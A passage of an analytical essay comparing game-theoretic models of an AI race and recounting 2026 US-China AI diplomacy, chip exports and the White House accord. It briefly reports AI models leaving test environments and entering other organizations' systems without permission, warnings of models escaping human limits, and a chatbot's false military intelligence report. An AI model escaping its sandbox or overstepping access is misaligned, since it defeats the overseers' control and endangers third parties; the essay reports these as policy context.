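Their fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when the states are unequal. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the front-runner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

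In the model, when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the whole prize. The states are choosing between careful and careless development, so the thresholds apply only loosely to the moratorium on superintelligence that the paper is meant to defend.

### When a larger prize leads to racing

The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 instead of measuring it in dollars, so making every payoff a thousand times larger would not change the thresholds. The winner's payoff matters only relative to the loser's and to the harm from a catastrophe.

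*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows the same for the 2013 model by adding a clause under which the winner donates part of its profits. If all teams value the donated money a little less than their own profits, the clause reduces the payoffs of winning and losing alike, but this reduction doesn't affect how safely teams behave. The clause makes them safer only by narrowing the gap between winner and loser. For example, if the winner gives away half its profits and teams value the donations at 80 percent of their own profits, everyone's payoffs shrink by 10 percent, but effective hostility falls from 1 to 0.56. With a capability gap of 0.3, the chance of disaster drops from 70 to 46 percent.

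A larger prize does make racing more attractive if the loser's payoff or the cost of catastrophe doesn't grow with it. This is easiest to see in dollars. If one multiplies the thresholds of Roussel and colleagues by the value of winning, two equal states with an uncertainty of 0.1 prefer to pause when:

value of winning + cost of catastrophe ≥ 2.59 × prize, if the rival pauses

value of winning + cost of catastrophe ≥ 9.86 × prize, if the rival races

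The value of winning is everything AI adds for the winner, not just the prize. The cost of catastrophe probably doesn't grow with the prize or the value of winning, because a country can lose only what it has. For a country that produces $30 trillion a year, losing all future output would cost $600 trillion at a 5 percent discount rate. The table shows how large the value of winning must be, given this cost, before a state races.

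| Winner's advantage | Races against a racing rival if winning is worth more than | Races against a pausing rival if winning is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68 trillion | $377 trillion |
| 0.7 | $102 trillion | $738 trillion |
| 0.2 | $617 trillion | never |
| 0.1 | never | never |

In the large scenario, the whole gain was worth about $49 trillion, and the prize for a seven-month lead was 5 to 12 percent of it. With an advantage that small, a state has no reason to race against a pausing rival, however much AI adds to output. Even at 12 percent, the state would race against a racing rival only if winning were worth more than $3,000 trillion. A gain of $49 trillion would be too little even if the winner took all of it. On economic grounds alone, a state that accepts the 15 percent risk shouldn't race for a gain of this size. To race, it would have to expect something like explosive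 growth, or a military advantage worth far more than the income.

A government could also race because it doubted the danger. If it put the risk at 1 percent but still expected careless development to give it the same 82 percent chance of winning, it would race against a pausing rival unless a catastrophe would cost more than 38 times what winning was worth. In a winner-takes-all contest, a gain of $16 trillion would then be enough to make it race. Cutting the perceived risk from 15 to 1 percent has a much larger effect than any plausible change in the economic estimates.

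Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023, and cite open letters, polls, AI safety summits and new government safety institutes. But a government can set up an institute without believing in a 15 percent risk, and Trump has since called such warnings a hoax.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher published in August 2026, treats a pause as a real halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one side builds it while the other holds back, it either wins or causes a catastrophe, so it gains by breaking the halt only when the risk is below:

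value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the halt is stable when the risk of catastrophe is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The harm from losing doesn't affect this threshold, because a state whose rival has stopped can't lose the race. If winning is worth $49 trillion and a catastrophe costs $600 trillion, the threshold is 7.6 percent.

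If states stop AI development altogether, the total size of the gain matters again. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a cautious state still enjoys the benefits of AI, so only the winner's share tempts it to hurry. Under a halt, a state gives up everything AI would add, so it might break the agreement just to get richer, even if it didn't care about beating its rival. A halt that ended after a few years would fall between these two cases.

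The argument that the harm of a catastrophe must far exceed the benefit of winning also has critics. One reader replied to the post that leaders could value winning as much as they fear extinction, for instance because an AI that cured ageing could save their own lives. The post's author doubts that heads of government think this way, but finds it more plausible that people who run AI companies do.

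### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use payoffs that one can fill in with dollars directly. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is below half. As soon as either country accelerates, both bear the same cost, which stands for loss of control, misuse or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

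(0.5 − the careful country's chance of coming first) × (first country's payoff − second country's payoff) > shared cost

Otherwise they are in a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The prize is the difference between the two payoffs, so here a larger prize can create a prisoner's dilemma by itself if the shared cost stays the same.

Suppose a careful country has a one-in-four chance against a hasty rival. In the large scenario, a seven-month lead was worth $2.8 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate, and a quarter of that is $0.7 trillion. At the same rate, losing all future output would cost the country $1,000 trillion, or $10 trillion for each percentage point of risk. The two countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma only if haste adds less than 0.07 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. In the explosive scenario, with a prize of $44 trillion, the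 limit rises to 1.1 percentage points. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes either that haste adds very little danger or that the prize is much larger than the economic estimates.

A trust game can still end in a race. In all of RAND's versions, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because its rival's acceleration brings the shared harm whether or not it joins in. That assumption is quite strong, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racing country might add to the danger. If it did, a country could sometimes do better by staying out of the race.

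They also consider countries that invest year after year without knowing when AGI will arrive. If both commit to one path until then, careful development is stable when:

(chance that AGI arrives this year ÷ chance that it doesn't) × (gain from accelerating alone − shared cost) < yearly return on careful development − yearly return on accelerating alone

The gain from accelerating alone is the left side of the earlier condition, which is $0.7 trillion in the example. If the shared cost is $0.2 trillion and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, careful development has to yield about $56 billion a year more until AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield $500 billion a year more.

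This helps cooperation only if careful development earns more in the meantime. If companies earn more each year by moving fast, which seems likely while customers pay extra for the best models, a distant AGI makes restraint harder. Countries are better able to cooperate if they can punish each other. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, patient countries can both stay careful as long as each earns more per year than it would if both raced. The threat works only if each can tell when the other has accelerated.

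Two other papers also conclude that the danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with better prospects for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches this result by assuming that states care most about survival, without using payoff numbers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a series of games and finds that risks which accumulate over time could make states willing to cooperate against the spread of AGI.

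### The "suicide region"

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) concludes almost the opposite, that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether states race. Tan starts by asking why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI despite enormous uncertainty, when in finance a company that can make a risky investment now or later usually does better to wait until it knows more.

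In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets most or all of its value but pays for the investment. The longer the states wait, the more safety research they do and the likelier it is that the AGI will be safe. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe:

leader's payoff = chance of safety × leader's share × value of AGI − chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe − investment

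follower's payoff = chance of safety × follower's share × value of AGI − chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

A state wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. States race to deploy once the value of AGI passes:

investment ÷ (chance of safety × (1 − 2 × follower's share))

Deploying AGI is worthwhile in itself only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which usually requires a much higher value. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because states in that range deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

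Suppose the winner takes everything, AGI is worth 3 and the investment costs 1 (in, say, trillions of dollars), and the chance of safety is 85 percent. The last column adds the payoff if neither state deploys.

| Cost of catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.45 | −3 | 0 |
| 200 | −28.45 | −30 | 0 |

Going first is worth 1.55 more than following in both rows, although the loss from a catastrophe is ten times as large in the second. With a loss of 20, the suicide region runs from a value of 1.18 to 4.71.

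Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would not by itself slow the race, and could even speed it up if each state thought it was more careful than its rival. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, then going first instead of letting the rival do so reduces its expected loss by 0.10 × 20 = 2. That is more than the whole investment, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing.

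States stop racing in this model if they share the gains or if the leader alone faces an extra penalty. If they split the value equally, neither gains by going first. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the follower gets about 43 percent of the value. An extra penalty of 20, imposed only on the leader after a catastrophe, would lower the leader's payoff to −4.45, so it would rather follow. But no authority stands above the United States and China to impose the penalty. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) therefore proposes a voluntary scheme to fund safety research from the gains that competitors would otherwise spend on racing.

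Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues because they compare different alternatives. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, so someone will deploy either way and restraint can't prevent the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues include the case where both states hold back, which does prevent it. In the last column of the table, a state that trusts its rival not to deploy gets 0 by waiting and −1.45 by going first, so it waits. A worse catastrophe would make waiting even more attractive.

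Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first survives, so the cost of war stays in the calculation and deters an attack. The equation Tan gives for that case, with AGI in place of the first strike, is the one a state would use if it trusted its rival to wait.

The two models give similar results when the rival is certain to race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, joining a race already under way raises the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points. Most of the risk is therefore the same whether or not a state joins, and it drops out of the state's decision, as it does in Tan's model. Tan's result describes states that no longer expect restraint from each other well, but it doesn't show that states must lose that expectation. A warning shot could still help if it convinced each government that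 the other was now frightened enough to stop.

### A race between companies

The models so far show whether competitors race, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is about how much faster they go. In its model, three AI companies pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. If it devotes less, safety researchers have more time to learn things that make every later AI model safer.

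In the model, racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint value, they would use only 0.06 percent for that research, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. That small share would be enough to finish in 69 months because computing power doubles every six months.

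Gan separates two reasons for the haste. One is the contest, since a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market. The other is the shared hazard, a danger that one developer's haste creates for everyone. A company counts only a third of the danger it adds and ignores the two-thirds that falls on the others. It will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard over the takeoff by at least:

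number of companies × monthly discount rate + reward for a month's head start × (number of companies − 1) × prize's share of total value

= 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

Under a common rule, the companies together would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

| | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
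| No contest, but each counts a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each counts all of its hazard | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that the contest accounts for depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule. If companies already count their full hazard, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of that difference. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and the shared hazard accounts for more of the danger than the contest does.

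The prize again matters only in proportion to the stake each company keeps even if it loses the contest. A catastrophe would destroy both the prize and the stakes, so making them all ten times larger changes nothing. Gan tests what happens when the prize changes relative to the stakes, and the result can be expressed as a winner's advantage.

| Prize compared with one company's stake | Winner's advantage | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
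|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 8% | 49% |
| 3 times as large | 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 0.9 | 95% | 81% |

More competitors also make the race faster. Two companies would spend 11 percent on capability research and finish in almost 28 months, while four would spend as much as the model allows and finish in under 15. If only one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut their spending only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that bound all three.

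More safety research helps less than one might expect, because it makes speed less dangerous and so gives companies less reason to slow down. If companies each spent 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would spend the other 75 percent on capability research and still face a 54 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan therefore expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

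All these numbers depend on inputs that Gan presents as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the reward for a head start so that the model produced that share. The large role of the contest therefore follows partly from this assumption. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no reward for a head start would make companies choose to spend exactly half.

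The model is also about companies, not states. A company counts the loss of its own business in a catastrophe, but not the deaths of its customers. A government that cared about its citizens would count far more of the damage and might choose a slower pace. But unlike a company, it might also value a lead for military reasons.

In the model, publishing research would slow the companies down. If each company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance the same shared technology, so each company would weigh the danger and the benefit in the same proportion as someone setting a common rule would. The companies would slow to the 69-month pace without anyone ordering them to.

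In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, which would bring back part of the contest. Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, an effect that Gan leaves out. A government that wants to stay ahead of China would therefore have reason to oppose publication, even if it slowed the race between American companies.

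## What the United States and China have done

A government that valued its lead in AI above disputed land would give up territorial aims to protect that lead. It would also refuse to sell its rival what it needs to catch up, and would spend on AI as heavily as states at war spend on their armies. In 2026 the United States refused to slow its AI industry but kept offering chips to China. China pressed its claim to Taiwan, called for human control of AI, and bought few of the chips it was offered.

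### The September summit

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, his first in more than a decade, and raised both Taiwan and AI. The United States has long said that it does not "support" Taiwanese independence. Xi wanted it to "oppose" independence, which would raise doubts about whether Washington would defend the island. Trump's officials gave no sign that they would change the wording, according to The Business Times' *‘Thucydides Trap’, Taiwan warning and AI divide*.

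After visiting Beijing in May, Trump held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip". Geo News (2026) reports that some Asian allies, and some Republicans, feared he would soften American support for Taiwan in exchange for economic gains.

Trump would not bargain over AI. During the visit he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and rely on the Justice Department instead of new guardrails. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He estimated the American lead at a year or a year and a half, about twice what public tests suggest. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

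So Trump treated weapons for a disputed island as negotiable and the lead in AI as something to keep, as the argument predicts. But Taiwan isn't American land, and Taiwan would have paid for the weapons. Washington lost little by delaying the sale, and Trump could resume it at any time. Neither government reported an offer that would have made him choose between AI and Taiwan, such as Chinese restraint on AI in return for concessions on Taiwan.

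Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted looser controls on American technology, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip exports off the agenda. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

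A near miss may explain the incident channel. In the spring, during the American war with Iran, US military analysts used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN revealed this on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese negotiators met in New York for eight hours of talks, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Neither government has confirmed a connection. The near miss can't explain the dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start one, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

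### What came of the November dialogue

The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led a first round of AI talks in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary linked to Chinese state media, listed what that round should settle: a shared scale for grading AI risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

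Little seems to have come of it so far. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in December, and Bessent and He did not appear to have met again about them at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The governments still had to agree on what counts as an incident. One investor asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

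Trump and Xi themselves promised more when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Joe Biden and Xi made a similar pledge in 2024, but it covered only nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

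Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, but said superintelligence "may be too super". This was a clear change from September. The day before the announcement, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents.

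KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) connects the announcement to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump finds it easier to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a lead can help cooperation as well as hinder it. He still considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

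### A call to slow down, and an accord without a speed limit

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the leading AI labs to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei thinks American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

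Amodei's rule allows more caution than it may seem to. In a second essay he put the American lead at six to 12 months, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, a six-month lead would last a year and a 12-month lead two years. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Trump refused to slow down even though he believes the lead is a year or more, which would leave more room for a slowdown under the rule than Amodei's own estimate does.

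To lengthen the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The complaint is self-interested, but the problem behind it is real. In a trust game, China would hold back only if it believed that the United States was holding back too, and a slowdown that comes with a chip embargo looks to Beijing like an attempt to pull ahead.

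Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control yet expects Chinese AI to obey the Chinese state. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei describes military domination as what would happen if China kept control of its AI. Bauschard's stronger objection is that a lead is dangerous only if it lets one country do something the other can't counter, and that turning a better model into an army of drones also takes minerals, factories and trained engineers.

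Amodei and Altman say their companies have already slowed down. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Altman said the slowdown had hurt OpenAI's ability to compete. If these accounts are accurate, the most competitive companies in the field have shown some restraint without a binding rule. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objects that the same companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

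The US government did not adopt a speed limit. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, he and Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

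1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

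The clause about hacking responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models left a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check a company only against its own rules. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company could double its pace of development and still comply. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had ruled out a moratorium two weeks earlier because he thought it would make the United States lose its edge over China.

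### Selling chips to the rival

Washington's chip policy is hard to reconcile with a race in which nothing matters more than the lead. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nearly a year later the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

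These sales look like a poor bargain given the estimates of what a lead is worth. Suppose Chinese companies bought $10 billion of H200s in a year and the whole amount counted as a gain to the United States. One month of lead was worth about $32 billion to the American economy in the modest scenario and $220 billion in the large one. The sales would be worthwhile only if they shortened the lead by less than nine days in the first scenario, or a day and a half in the second.

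Trump defends the chip sales by saying that China makes chips too, and "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". That is a reasonable argument if American chips keep Chinese companies from investing in their own. But Bessent reports that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. A government that expected the next year or two of AI to be decisive would buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems willing to have less computing power now in order to depend less on the United States later. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, so they gave up less by ordering few H200s than it might appear.

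On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to close that route by requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except by companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits to keep the summit smooth. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he said.

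His officials also disagree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent wants a harder line and complained publicly that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict exports. Beijing knows about the split. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's unusually warm welcome for Trump as a way to hold off further controls.

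The US government has even taken its own country's best models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as a Lawfare article on the administration's de facto licensing of AI models recounted that October. Officials who cared only about leading would not have done this. But even if all work on the models had stopped, the 19-day withdrawal would have used up less than a tenth of a seven-month lead, so it is weak evidence of whether Washington would accept a delay long enough to let China catch up.

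### What China says it wants

China's cabinet set a goal in 2017 of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its later plans put at least as much weight on diffusion, the spread of AI to people who did not invent it. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. If Ding is right about how great powers rise, this plan could put China ahead even if it doesn't have the best model.

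Xi presents AI to other countries as something to share. In November 2025 he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and called AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later offered the BRICS group of emerging economies a shared community for open-source AI. Developers have taken up China's free models. Huxiu reports that in September Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a week on the marketplace OpenRouter, about three times as many as American models. A year earlier, American models handled 76 percent of the traffic.

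Sharing also suits a country in second place. Free models take customers from the leader, and a new international body based in Shanghai would give China more influence over the rules. China also guards its own technology, and blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. China's emphasis on adoption is good evidence that Beijing doesn't see AI only as a race to superintelligence, but weak evidence that it doesn't care who leads.

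Chinese officials do discuss losing control of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on governing AI. It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping limits set by humans, and that runaway self-improvement could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said he had not seen such strong language in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

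This concern has not led to support for a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute on AI strategy, wants the pace to depend on evidence and the market, as in civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. He also called for mandatory reporting of incidents. Both men accept limits on dangerous systems, but they disagree with Amodei about whether the most capable models are already dangerous enough to justify slowing all frontier development.

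### Money for AI and money for war

States at war over land often spend a large share of their economic output on the war. The table compares private investment in AI in 2024, using figures the Council on Foreign Relations cites, with SIPRI's estimates of military spending that year.

| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, China | $9.3 billion | 0.05% |
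| Private AI investment, United States | $109 billion | 0.4% |
| Military spending, China | $314 billion | 1.7% |
| Military spending, United States | $997 billion | 3.4% |
| Military spending, Russia | $149 billion | 7.1% |
| Military spending, Ukraine | $65 billion | 34% |

American spending on AI has since grown greatly. In February 2026 Bloomberg put the combined 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $650 billion, most of it for data centres and their equipment. That is 2 percent of US output and about two-thirds of what the country spent on its military in 2024. If the United States devoted as large a share of its output to AI as Russia devoted to its military, it would spend about $2.3 trillion a year.

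Companies would spend much of this money even without a foreign rival, so government spending is better evidence of how much a state values the lead. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 figure was about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's whole request. It is old and leaves out secret programmes and AI inside other weapons, but it would have to be many times larger to resemble the cost of a war.

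Governments can support AI without spending much, such as by issuing permits for power plants, loosening regulation and restricting a rival's access to chips. The table also omits the Chinese state's spending on AI. Neither the United States nor China has yet asked its taxpayers to make the kind of sacrifice for AI that Russians and Ukrainians have made for the Donbas.

### Who gains from talk of a race

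Washington talks about a race partly because companies have encouraged it to. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces their efforts to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's use of personal data. He warned that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

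Some of the people who made this case also profited from it. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it invested in the chips and energy that his essays said the country would need. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington.

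Some of the claims were doubtful. Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. But US private investment in AI was almost 12 times China's in 2024, so his claim could be true only of a narrower category of spending, such as government or military programmes.

Companies also use the race to argue against regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said that different rules in each state would "only slow us down" in the race with China, and advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument. If the lead is worth little, as Arbel and Tokson believe, companies that argue this way are asking the public to accept more danger for the sake of company profits.

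Yet commercial interest doesn't explain everything, because companies with different interests draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, while Anthropic, which calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI, wants to keep it from China so that democracies stay ahead. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and now works for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies (Chhabra, 2025). The policy loses Anthropic customers but also makes its models harder to copy.

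The rivalry also has a basis outside company advertising. China published its plan for leadership in AI before most of this lobbying began, and the United States imposed broad chip controls a month before ChatGPT came out. Bessent says attackers are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. Even Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race have sincere and legitimate concerns. Transformer has its own interest in the debate because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supported several organizations that shaped Biden's chip policy.

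The claim that the two countries are in a race can also become true, even though it began as lobbying. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country may see the other's investment as a threat and respond by investing more, which political scientists call a security dilemma. An American official who cites China's chip programme as proof of a race is now partly describing China's response to American controls.

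### What behaviour can reveal about motives

Trump's refusal to slow down would make equal sense if he thought the prize was huge, thought the danger was small, or expected China to continue whatever he did. His remark to the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements, suggests that his view of the danger matters a great deal. He turned towards joint guardrails after a run of outages and an election in which voters of both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, even though the American lead had not become less valuable. If the guardrails turn out to be real, they will support the race models' finding that a change in the perceived danger can affect a government's choice more than any plausible change in the size of the prize.

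A government's behaviour reveals what it values only when it has to give up one thing to get another. Trump has neither delivered nor cancelled the arms package, so it's impossible to tell what he would accept in exchange for it. Xi has not had to make such a choice either. In Shenzhen he again warned Washington to avoid a serious setback over Taiwan and again asked for AI to stay under human control, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. He could make both requests because neither required China to do anything it did not already want to do.

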